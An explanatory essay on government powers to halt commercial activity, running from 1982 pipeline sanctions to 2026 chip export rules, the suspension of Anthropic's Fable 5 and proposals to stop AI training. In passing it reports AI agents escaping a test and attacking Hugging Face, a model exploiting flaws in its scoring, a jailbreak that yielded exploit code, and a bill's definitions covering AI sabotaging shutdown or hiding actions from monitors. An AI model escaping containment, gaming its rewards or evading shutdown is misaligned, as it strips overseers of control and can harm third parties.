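In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, President Reagan stopped American exports of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. The Soviets were building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to western Europe, and European factories were making much of the machinery. On 18 June 1982 Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that made equipment under American licences, even if they had already signed contracts.

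Dresser France, a subsidiary of Dresser Industries of Dallas, had agreed in 1981 to supply 21 compressors for the pipeline. Its parent obeyed the American government and told it to stop. On 23 August the French government issued a requisition order that legally required delivery, and managers who refused could have faced prosecution. Dresser Industries asked a federal court in Washington to stop the American government from punishing the subsidiary, but the court refused. The first three compressors were loaded onto a Soviet ship at Le Havre on 26 August.

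The Commerce Department responded the same day by banning exports of any American goods or technology to Dresser France and to Creusot-Loire, the French contractor that had ordered the compressors. It later narrowed the ban to oil and gas equipment and imposed similar penalties on companies in Britain, Italy and West Germany that had also delivered. Accounts from the 1980s say that Dresser France also lost its connection to a technical database in Pittsburgh that it needed for its engineering work. If so, sanctions that cut off a foreign company's remote access to American computers date back at least to that decade.

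Dresser France obeyed the French government because it had more power over the company than the US government did. The factory and managers were in France, where the government could seize the goods and prosecute the staff, while the US government could only cut off future supplies. The American parent could comply with the US order by telling its subsidiary to stop, but it couldn't make French managers break French law. Even without a requisition, European courts could take control away from the parent. In 1965, the American company Fruehauf told its French subsidiary to cancel a sale of trailers bound for China, but a French court appointed a temporary administrator, who went ahead with the sale. In September 1982, a court in The Hague ordered Sensor, a Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver equipment for the Soviet Union despite Reagan's ban.

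The European Community argued that the ban broke international law because it regulated companies that were neither American nor in the United States. American officials replied that they were entitled to control American technology and foreign companies owned by Americans, and that some licensees had agreed by contract to follow American export rules. The reply is more convincing for technology than for ownership, because a company can read a licence's conditions before buying it, while a French company remains subject to French law after an American buys its shares.

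Reagan lifted the sanctions on 13 November 1982, less than five months after extending them. He said the allies had agreed on a common approach to trade with the Soviet Union, but France denied being party to any such agreement. The order had delayed some deliveries and started a serious quarrel among allies, but the pipeline was carrying gas to western Europe by 1984.

### The mine beside the missile base

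On 13 May 2024, President Biden issued a halt order against a cryptocurrency mining site in Cheyenne, Wyoming. Because the site was in the United States, no other government obstructed the order. MineOne, a company ultimately controlled by Chinese nationals, had bought the land in June 2022 and equipped it for mining. The site is within a mile of Francis E. Warren Air Force Base, which operates nuclear missiles. MineOne had not reported the purchase to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the group of federal agencies that reviews such deals. CFIUS began investigating after a tip from the public.

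The order names MineOne companies at several levels of ownership, from the British Virgin Islands down to Delaware. It prohibits them from owning the site directly or through affiliates, so MineOne could not comply by transferring the land to a sister company. A similar order at Fallow Lane would bind the foreign parent as well as the subsidiary that owns the land.

MineOne had 90 days, until 11 August, to remove its equipment and improvements, and 120 days, until 10 September, to sell the site. The order barred the companies from the site except to clear it, and CFIUS could object to a proposed buyer. The companies had to certify their compliance, and officials could inspect their premises and records. CFIUS could therefore check what the companies reported against what they had done, which Thailand had no clear way of doing during its pause.

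The order relies for enforcement on the attorney general, who can ask a federal court to compel a sale under the statute behind it. CFIUS's regulations also allowed civil fines of up to $250,000 or the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, although the fines were meant mainly for companies that break agreements with the committee. For a project the size of Fallow Lane, only a fine based on the transaction's value would be much of a deterrent.

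A company in MineOne's position also has less chance of winning in court than the offshore wind developers did. Under the statute, judges cannot review the president's decision to prohibit a deal, but they can review how the government reached it. In 2014, for example, the federal appeals court in Washington held that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence behind President Obama's order to give up its wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. Ralls later settled and sold the wind farms.

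A few days before the order, the American mining company CleanSpark had announced that it would buy two MineOne sites in Cheyenne, totalling 75 MW, for about $19 million. CleanSpark later listed Wyoming among the states where it mines, so the sale evidently went through. CFIUS keeps its cases confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether MineOne's machines had gone by 11 August. The order seems to have worked, but its aim was to remove an owner, so computing could resume in Cheyenne under a new one.

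### Subsidiaries that nobody has named

A government can restrict the companies it knows about by naming them, but an owner can register a new company faster than officials can add it to a list. Suppliers need a licence to provide controlled American goods to foreign companies on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and the department often refuses. In September 2025 it extended the list automatically to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. The list had about 3,400 parties, roughly 1,100 of them Chinese, according to a Reuters report in The Sun. The report cited an analysis by the research firm Kharon, which found that the change could affect thousands of subsidiaries.

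China's commerce ministry called the rule "extremely egregious" and said it threatened global supply chains. The Commerce Department replied that the rule closed a loophole. A trade lawyer warned that listed companies might restructure to escape it. For example, a listed company could reduce its stake in a subsidiary from 51% to 49%, but might still choose the subsidiary's managers and use everything the subsidiary buys.

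The rule was in force for only about six weeks before the United States suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, and the rule would return the next day unless the Commerce Department extended the pause. Whether a halt order can rely on this rule therefore depends partly on trade talks.

### Renting the chips

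The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Chinese companies responded partly by renting the chips remotely in other countries, especially in South-east Asia. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that this remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026.

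Earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department said it would enforce licence requirements on chips for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

On 16 November 2026 the department released a much broader rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls. The rule took effect three days later. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau, China or any other country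 under an American arms embargo.

The test depends on where a company has its headquarters, so registering abroad does not avoid it. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is registered in the Cayman Islands but run from Beijing, and a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore would count as Chinese. The rule also covers customers who act for someone else. If an independent Singaporean company rents chips to train a model for a Chinese one, the data centre is providing computing "for" the Chinese company, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The law firm adds that suppliers apparently have to ask who controls a customer as well as who owns it. A Chinese company that sold 2% of a subsidiary to bring its stake below 50% would gain little if it kept control.

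A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Buyers are exempt if they or their ultimate parents have headquarters in the United States, though their suppliers must report the sales every month. An American cloud company can keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a licence. The Thai government could only ask the developers of 49 data centres to stop building, but the United States government can now keep American chips out of any of them without an American owner.

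### How much computing is too much

The rule's threshold is 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power. For a typical AI chip, TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's rounder figure of 750.

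That is less than 1% of Fallow Lane's planned 100,000 chips, and it would draw about 0.75 MW. Fewer of the newer chips are needed to reach the threshold. About 330 of Nvidia's B200s would be enough, since each has a TPP of about 36,000. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, argues that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. This is true of any that rent mainly to Chinese companies, but the rule counts only the computing provided to restricted customers, so a huge data centre with no such customers stays below the threshold.

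Suppose Fallow Lane is in Malaysia and rents 800 H100s, about 12.7 million TPP in total, to a Chinese company. The licence requirement then applies to further advanced chips for the data centre, including those meant for other customers, because it depends on the chips' destination. Fallow Lane could lose its supply over a customer that uses 0.8% of the site. It would therefore have a strong reason to cut that customer to 700 chips or drop it, even before US officials had looked at the case.

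Splitting computing between sites to stay under the threshold is harder under the American rule than under the Dutch one, because the American rule adds up the computing at linked data centres, meaning those networked to share work as a single resource, however far apart they are. Two linked sites that each provided 400 H100s to the same Chinese customer would together exceed the threshold. If the operator cut the link, each site would be under the threshold, but the customer could no longer use them as one cluster. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

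An exception covers systems that only recommend products or content, such as the software that chooses the next video on a social media app. It might apply to some of the work at TikTok's planned data centres in Thailand. It does not cover systems that generate text or video, but inspectors would find it very hard to tell from outside which kind of work a rack of chips was doing.

### When a licence requirement becomes a halt

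Legally, the rule requires a licence and does not order anyone to switch off a machine. But an operator whose data centre was already providing this much computing to restricted companies had 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wanted to continue. Applying by that date is not enough. If BIS has not granted the licence by the deadline, the operator must stop serving the customer, even if BIS would have approved the application in March.

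An operator who carries on without a licence will "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a company that plans to double in size, because it will need more American chips, but a weaker one to a company whose data halls are full and whose existing machines can earn rent for several years. American law also allows fines and, for deliberate violations, up to 20 years in prison, though prosecutors would first have to get the defendant into an American court.

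Some operators will not know how the rule applies to them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) says the rule leaves open important questions about which existing arrangements get the 90 days. The rule is also inconsistent on recommendation systems. Its main text exempts them, but its introduction implies that existing operators will need a licence for them after 90 days, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.

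BIS will consider applications case by case, which is better for applicants than the presumption of refusal that applies to most direct sales to China. Its decisions could mean a halt for most Chinese customers or for very few, depending on how many licences it grants. A later administration could also change the outcome without a new rule by telling officials to grant more licences.

### Suppliers who did not ask

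A supplier breaks the rule only if it has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, which under American export law includes awareness that such use is highly probable (Jones Day, *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power*, 2026). Suppliers must also find out whether a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. National Law Review (2026) describes the missing information as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before going ahead, so the supplier can still look for the answer elsewhere.

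As a result, a data centre that hid its customers behind shell companies and nondisclosure agreements would probably lose its chip supply, and officials would not need to identify the customers first.

The rule still depends heavily on written records. Satellites can show how large a data centre is, but not who is renting the chips. A Chinese company could rent them through an intermediary whose ownership looks harmless, and the first place to look for evidence of this would be the data centre's records. The data centre has a conflict of interest, because it keeps those records and also earns the rent. Suppliers have a similar conflict, although the presumption of knowledge gives them more to lose.

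Someone must also notice when a customer changes after the chips arrive. If a data centre later begins providing restricted computing, its owner or operator must obtain a licence, even if the current owner was not party to the original sale. Suppliers who ship without a licence must tell the recipient about this duty, so a foreign operator will struggle to claim it didn't know the rule.

### The lenders

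Banks reacted before the rule took effect. By Tuesday 17 November, they had frozen work on a $480 million loan to Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company that planned to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance to use in Malaysia. Some of the bankers considered the loan dead, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *Banks pause US$480 million chip loan tied to China’s ByteDance*, a Bloomberg report in The Business Times. At Fallow Lane's cost of about $20,000 per chip, the loan would have bought 24,000 chips, about 32 times the threshold.

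Other loans ran into trouble within days, according to Bloomberg reports published by NDTV (*Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs*) and The Business Times (*‘Data centre financing may hit the brakes’*). Nearly all the details come from unnamed bankers.

| Borrower | Loan | Location | Chinese customer | Lenders' reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres | $6.6 billion | Malaysia | ByteDance | Some delayed a decision |
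| Aolani Cloud | $480 million | Malaysia | ByteDance | Work frozen |
| Digital Halo | $372 million | Malaysia | Alibaba | One bank withdrew |
| GMI Cloud | $300 million | Thailand | Tencent | At least one fund declined |
| PaleBlueDot AI | $255 million | Japan | Xiaohongshu | One lender sought legal opinions |

The lenders had two reasons to worry. If a Chinese customer has to leave, the borrower may be unable to repay, because customer contracts often serve as security for these loans. The lenders could also break the law, since American export rules forbid anyone to finance a controlled item knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The PaleBlueDot lender had reason to ask for advice because the restriction on serving Chinese companies applies in Japan too, even though Japan is not one of the five countries for which every shipment needs a licence.

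Lenders can also write the government's rule into a private contract. *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan* (Dina, 2026) reports that Citi and JPMorgan added chip-export terms to the Bridge loan. GMI Cloud's proposed loan would require it to repay the full amount early if the United States put Tencent on a restricted list. Katten advises lenders to check borrowers' compliance and to treat some breaches as defaults. A borrower would be much less willing to risk having to repay $300 million at once than to risk a dispute with a distant regulator.

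Freezing loans is faster than most of the enforcement in the other cases, and BIS did not have to send anyone to Malaysia. But it blocks only future chip purchases. Machines already running for ByteDance can keep running until the operator switches them off or a lender calls in an existing loan. Lenders may also refuse to fund lawful projects as a precaution. S&P analysts, quoted by NDTV, expected lenders to remain more cautious even if Washington reversed the rule at once.

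Banks that lend mainly to American technology companies face less risk. An executive at OCBC, a Singapore bank, said the bank expected no material risk for that reason, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad. Aolani told Bloomberg that it was working with regulators and lenders to deliver its project in full compliance. If BIS gives it a licence, the loan could be revived.

### Does the law reach a service?

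Companies have a fairly good argument that BIS has exceeded its powers. The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing over the internet was not an export. The customer receives the results of a calculation, while the chip stays where it is. BIS also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) treats this support as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law.

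BIS calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". Its regulations give this claim some support, because they require licences for transfers within a foreign country and define a transfer to include a change in an item's end use or end user. On that reading, a chip in Malaysia can be transferred without being moved. The argument is strongest for new shipments, because BIS has long restricted exports according to what the buyer will do with the goods. It is weaker for chips that were installed before the rule and whose use has not changed since.

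BIS's claims about what its rules already covered are more contentious. Since October 2023, the rules have required a licence for chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now says that this always covered data centres where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of the computing. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) objects that many companies will be surprised to learn that their business has been illegal for three years. Morrison Foerster calls these claims by BIS contestable.

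BIS encourages companies that broke the older rule to report themselves. If Fallow Lane, for example, had rented 60% of its chips to a Chinese company since 2024, its licence application would describe an arrangement that BIS already considers a violation. If it did not apply, it would have to drop the customer or break the new rule. A promise not to penalise past rentals would probably bring in more applications and give BIS better information about who is using the chips.

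### Host governments and a second order

Singapore has responded much more mildly than France did in 1982. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said Singapore does not enforce American export controls but will not let anyone use its territory to evade them, according to El Balad. He offered to cooperate with the American authorities and to act firmly against breaches of Singapore's own laws. In the week before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported. Those records could help American investigators as well as Malaysian ones.

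Washington has also threatened the host countries. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions or tighter limits on chip exports. A government that ordered a data centre to keep serving ByteDance, as France ordered Dresser to deliver its compressors, would risk the chip supply of every other data centre in the country. France took a similar risk, but it badly wanted the pipeline, and the compressors were nearly ready to ship. A data centre needs new chips every few years, so a host country that defied Washington would still depend on future shipments.

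A conflicting order is more likely to come from China. Under rules it issued in 2021, China's commerce ministry can forbid compliance with foreign laws it considers unjustified, and Chinese companies can sue those who comply and cause them losses. If the ministry used this power against the chip rule, an operator that cut off ByteDance could face a claim in a Chinese court. An operator with offices or customers in China would risk losses there, but one that owned nothing in China and depended on Nvidia would probably obey the US government, for much the same reason that Dresser France obeyed the French government.

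## Orders to stop an AI developer's models or training

The US Commerce Department used export law to take an American company's finished AI models out of service in June 2026, five months before it restricted remote access to chips. The company, Anthropic, had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of organisations that defend software against attack. On Friday evening the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access, and within hours the company had switched off both models for every customer.

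### The June directive

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including those on Anthropic's staff, and gave no details of the security concern. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) gives the deadline as 90 minutes.

The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular export (Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*). The government has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Anthropic could legally still have served foreigners if it obtained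 a licence, but it had no chance of getting one in 90 minutes.

Anthropic went further than the order required because it couldn't tell which of its users were foreign. Their locations wouldn't have shown this, since the order covered a French student in Boston but not an American in Paris. Checking passports would have misclassified lawful permanent residents, whom the export rules do not count as foreign. The order therefore led to a worldwide shutdown, even though the law behind it gives the department no obvious power to cut off Americans.

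The shutdown also affected customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to restore access on all three clouds as quickly as possible, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that access returned soon after 1 July. It is unclear whether Anthropic or the cloud companies had cut off access, or whether the cloud companies also received orders. Amazon's researchers had found the weakness that led to the order.

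The directive does not seem to have stopped any training. The licence requirement named two finished models, and Anthropic trained a new safety classifier (a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests) while those models were offline. The directive did restrict internal use by barring foreign staff from both models. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) warned that such a control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

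Anyone could check the public part of the shutdown in seconds by trying to use the model, but checking whether a foreign engineer at Anthropic was still using it would have required access to the company's records.

### Whether using a model is an export

The government's legal case depends on what it was controlling. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities: the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), its answers, and access to the running model.

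Export law applies most naturally to the weights, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees. An answer from the model might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a cyber weapon. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but most people were not asking for that kind of information.

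Access is the hardest to treat as an export. American rules treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing any of the underlying technology, so Harvard Law Review raises the objection that remote computing is a service, not an export. Lawyers later made the same objection to the chip rule.

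The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review counters that the rules do not treat giving ordinary compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously work backwards from it to the source code.

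The letter also cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in specified countries, including China and Russia, but the letter's ban applied to every foreigner. The government would probably have struggled to defend the ban on ordinary users inside the United States.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later. The offshore wind developers needed at least 21 days to win an injunction, so an order with a doubtful legal basis can easily last the 18 days that this one did.

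### How the suspension ended

The two sides disagreed about how serious the weakness was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had shown how to get round Fable's safeguards in a way that could make a cyber weapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and issued the order as a last resort when the company refused. Anthropic said the technique had produced only minor findings.

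Anthropic's later tests support its view, though the company stood to benefit from this result. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including older and weaker ones, and reported that all of them could do it.

The company trained the new classifier anyway. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change and said his department had been working with Anthropic on the model's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove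 (2026).

Anthropic also made promises that went well beyond fixing the reported weakness. It offered officials expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and computing power for government research. Some of this built on existing cooperation, but a company whose main product is offline is in a poor position to bargain, and the government ended the dispute with more influence over future releases than it had before.

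### Voluntary review or a licence

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. It directed officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order stated that this part did not authorise compulsory licensing.

The framework soon looked less voluntary. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model in June, under protest, at the government's request, although the request rested only on voluntary agreements. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

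The pressure on developers can fairly be called de facto licensing. A developer who had watched Anthropic lose its newest models on a Friday evening would think hard before refusing a review. But under a real licensing law, developers would know what they had to prove and could appeal against a refusal. An unpublished framework has the same weakness as China's window guidance, because developers can't be sure what they must do to comply.

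### Forty instruments, seven with binding powers

The Commerce Department used export law partly because the United States has no law for stopping an AI model. Few other places have much law for this either. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, examined forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, executive measures, international principles, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. He left out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, and does not claim to have covered every country.

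He classified each instrument by mechanism and target. The mechanism could be a public authority's power to order a halt, a private company's duty to carry one out, or a requirement that the system have a built-in means of stopping. The target could be a running system, a service or its use, a product's presence on the market, or the decision to develop or deploy a model. He did not count a power to suspend a single user. Seven of the forty instruments contained a binding provision.

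| Law | Who can order or must carry out a halt | What stops |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, for general-purpose models; national authorities and organisations using a system, for high-risk systems | The model's availability, or the system's sale or use |
| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency, to prevent imminent harm to life or body | The running system |
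| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | The science minister, after an investigation finds a breach | The violation, which may mean the service |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | State agencies, developers and providers, after a serious incident | The running system |
| China, generative AI rules of 2023 | Regulators, if a provider refuses to correct a fault or the case is serious | The service |
| China, human-like AI rules of 2026 | The provider, on finding a major security threat; regulators, if it refuses to correct a fault | The service |
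| California, AI Transparency Act | The provider, if a licensee disables the labelling of AI-made content | That licensee's use |

None of the seven powers is aimed at the decision to develop a model, so none is designed to stop a training run. The count also gives equal weight to powers of different strength. California's law can end one company's licence over a missing label while the same model runs everywhere else, whereas Vietnam can suspend a whole system.

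Perez also had two language models from different companies independently classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Of the 1,213 he kept, about 80% involved no stop. In 632 of those, a stop had been possible but something it required was missing. In 506 of the 632, legal authority was missing rather than technology. This result depends heavily on counting harms from deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. For AI agents, which act on their own over many steps, technology was missing in 30 cases and authority in only 5. A new law alone might therefore help least with agents, the systems its supporters worry about most.

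### What the European Commission can do

The Commission has the only binding power in the survey that applies directly to general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build products. Under the AI Act, it can require a provider to restrict a model's availability, or to withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

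To act against Fable 5, the Commission would not have needed to argue that answering a question was an export, or to sort users by nationality. But its power is limited to the European market, whereas the American letter covered foreigners everywhere. The power is also limited to a model's availability, so it would not seem to apply to a model that a company is still training or uses only internally.

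The Act's rules for high-risk systems, which can include those built on top of these models, could leave a contractor with a duty to act on a system it has no means of stopping. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, normally takes over the provider's legal duties. The original developer may still be running the underlying model. In that case, the developer can stop the system but owes the firm only cooperation and reasonable technical access.

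### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in the US House of Representatives would give an official direct power to stop a running model. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. By early October it was with a House subcommittee. Like the data-centre moratorium, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to keep the ability to stop a model from answering, end or suspend users' access to it, and shut it down. The homeland security secretary could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging an instruction to shut it down, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

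The weakness that led to the June directive would probably not have qualified under the bill, because the bill requires an incident and Amazon's researchers had reported only a risk. It is also unclear whether the case that made the bill urgent would qualify. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the bill excludes events in structured testing. The government could argue that the test stopped being controlled when the agents escaped, though a clearer definition would avoid the dispute.

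The bill deals with subsidiaries better than most of the orders in other cases. It applies to a company that offers a model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The revenue of every company under common control counts toward that threshold, so a developer could not escape the bill by spreading its sales among subsidiaries.

The size threshold is less secure because it depends on cloud prices. A model is covered if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing prices. At $2 an hour, a training run that needs 70 million hours on H100 chips costs $140 million, so the model is covered. If the price falls to $1, a run of the same size costs $70 million, and the model is not covered. The secretary could correct this, because the bill requires a yearly update of the definitions.

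Under the bill, a developer that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users, and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then verify compliance through an audit, the system's data or an inspection. The penalty for disobeying could reach $20 million a day, which is about 15 times the daily revenue of the smallest company covered but around 15% of the daily revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year.

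The bill contains little about training. Its listed measures concern models that respond to users, and it covers only companies that offer a model to others. A laboratory that kept its most capable model for its own research could fall outside the bill's definition with respect to that model.

### Stopping a training run

Developers have sometimes stopped training voluntarily. Perez reports that Anthropic rolled back part of a model's training in February 2026 after finding that the model had learned to exploit flaws in how its work was scored, and froze some training environments in April. Anthropic disclosed neither until August. If a company can stop training for months without outsiders knowing, it could probably continue training undetected for months after an order to stop.

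SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down a training run, the resulting model and every version under their control. It would have extended the requirement to operators of computing clusters. But a copy held by an independent contractor is not under the developer's control, and a cluster abroad might not be subject to California law.

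Proposals for a "compute pause button" would instead let governments stop training through the hardware it needs. Below the software, someone can interrupt a running system at three main points: the processors, the servers and the power supply. None of the laws Perez surveyed covers any of them.

Controls built into the chips would have the widest reach. One proposed design would put a security module in each chip and require a licence key that must be renewed periodically. If the regulator stopped renewing keys, chips would stop working in a subsidiary's data centre or a rented foreign cluster as well as at home. Chip makers would have to build the module, and foreign buyers would have to accept that another government could disable their machines. The millions of chips already in use would be unaffected unless their makers could add the control through software.

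To halt a job at the servers, the government needs the cooperation of the data-centre operator, who can shut down the machines running that job and leave the rest on. However, the operator may belong to the same company as the developer, and the order does not apply abroad unless the operator has a parent company that the government can reach. Cutting the power is less precise and could corrupt records that investigators need. At Fallow Lane, it would also require the city's cooperation, and the government would still have to deal with the diesel generators.

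None of these measures destroys the work already done. A saved copy of a half-trained model with a trillion parameters takes up roughly 14 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can send abroad in about three hours. Suppose Fallow Lane's 100,000 chips would need a month to train a model and the government stops them halfway. A foreign subsidiary that rents 10,000 similar chips could finish the training in about five months. The order would have delayed the model by months but not prevented it, so regulators would also need to secure the saved copies.

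### Cloud providers as enforcers

Many developers rent their computing, so a government could order cloud companies to cut them off, as Heim and colleagues proposed. The government would need a few large companies to cooperate instead of thousands of customers. American cloud companies also operate abroad, so an order to a parent company could reach many foreign data centres without going through their host governments.

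But the provider has to know whom it is serving. A subsidiary or contractor can open an account if the order names only the developer. The developer can also divide its work among several providers, so that none sees enough computing to recognise a large run. An effective order would have to cover affiliates and anyone acting for the developer, and providers would have to pool their records. The November chip rule has similar requirements about customers' ownership, but they apply to Chinese companies, not American laboratories.

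Foreign providers could keep serving a developer that American providers had dropped, and threatening their chip supplies would not stop the machines they already had. Developers with their own data centres are a more basic problem, because the order would have to be enforced by the same company that wants to break it.

Even cloud companies that are separate from a developer can have a stake in whether it is shut down. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it with computing and wrote the report that led to the June shutdown. Google and Microsoft also build their own models. A provider might protect a developer it had invested in or be too willing to cut off a rival, so someone else should decide whether an order applies.

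### Stopping at home first

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called in July for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". A government that wanted such a capacity could halt large training runs at home without waiting for a treaty, then ask other countries to join. It could show them how it measures runs and inspects data centres, and its offer to stop would be more believable because it had already shown it could stop its own companies.

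All the major domestic developers would have to comply, along with the cloud companies and chip suppliers that serve them. The order should bind ultimate parents and every company they control, as the MineOne order did in Wyoming. Otherwise a developer could idle its American cluster while a foreign subsidiary continued training from a saved copy of the model. Even if the order is well drafted, a host government that values the work might order the subsidiary to continue, as happened with Dresser.

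A halt is harder to enforce against an independent contractor abroad. If the contractor receives the code, data and a partly trained model before the halt begins, it may be able to continue training without further instructions. Regulators could restrict such transfers as soon as they announced the plan, but they would have to do so before developers had time to react. A domestic halt that took months to pass Congress would give them ample warning.

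### Cost, rivals and abuse

A stop order halts useful work along with dangerous work. Anthropic said the June order recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard elsewhere would halt nearly every new model. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that all software has flaws that need fixing, so finding one cannot by itself justify a shutdown. Defenders also lost a tool for finding those flaws.

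One reply is to make the response fit the danger. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) criticises the lack of a standard way to evaluate risks and of proportionate remedies. Before switching a model off, officials could slow it down, disable one ability or suspend certain users. The kill-switch bill would allow these steps and would have officials consider whether a halt would disrupt critical infrastructure. If training is halted, the cluster's owner could recover some of the lost income by using it to run existing models.

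Competition with other countries is a harder problem. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* argues that strict export controls encourage buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop alternatives, as happened with communications satellites and encryption. Supporters reply that these controls keep the best technology away from rivals. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) doubt that export controls can stop advanced AI from spreading, but argue that the United States could regulate it at home without stifling competition.

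The objection is stronger against a long halt on training than against a short suspension of one model. Eighteen days without Fable 5 probably did little for foreign developers' research, though it may have made customers wary of relying on American models. A year without large training runs could let rivals catch up. Supporters could limit that risk by setting an end date or making an extension depend on other countries joining. But a halt that ends whenever a rival refuses to join would do little to prevent the dangers that prompted it.

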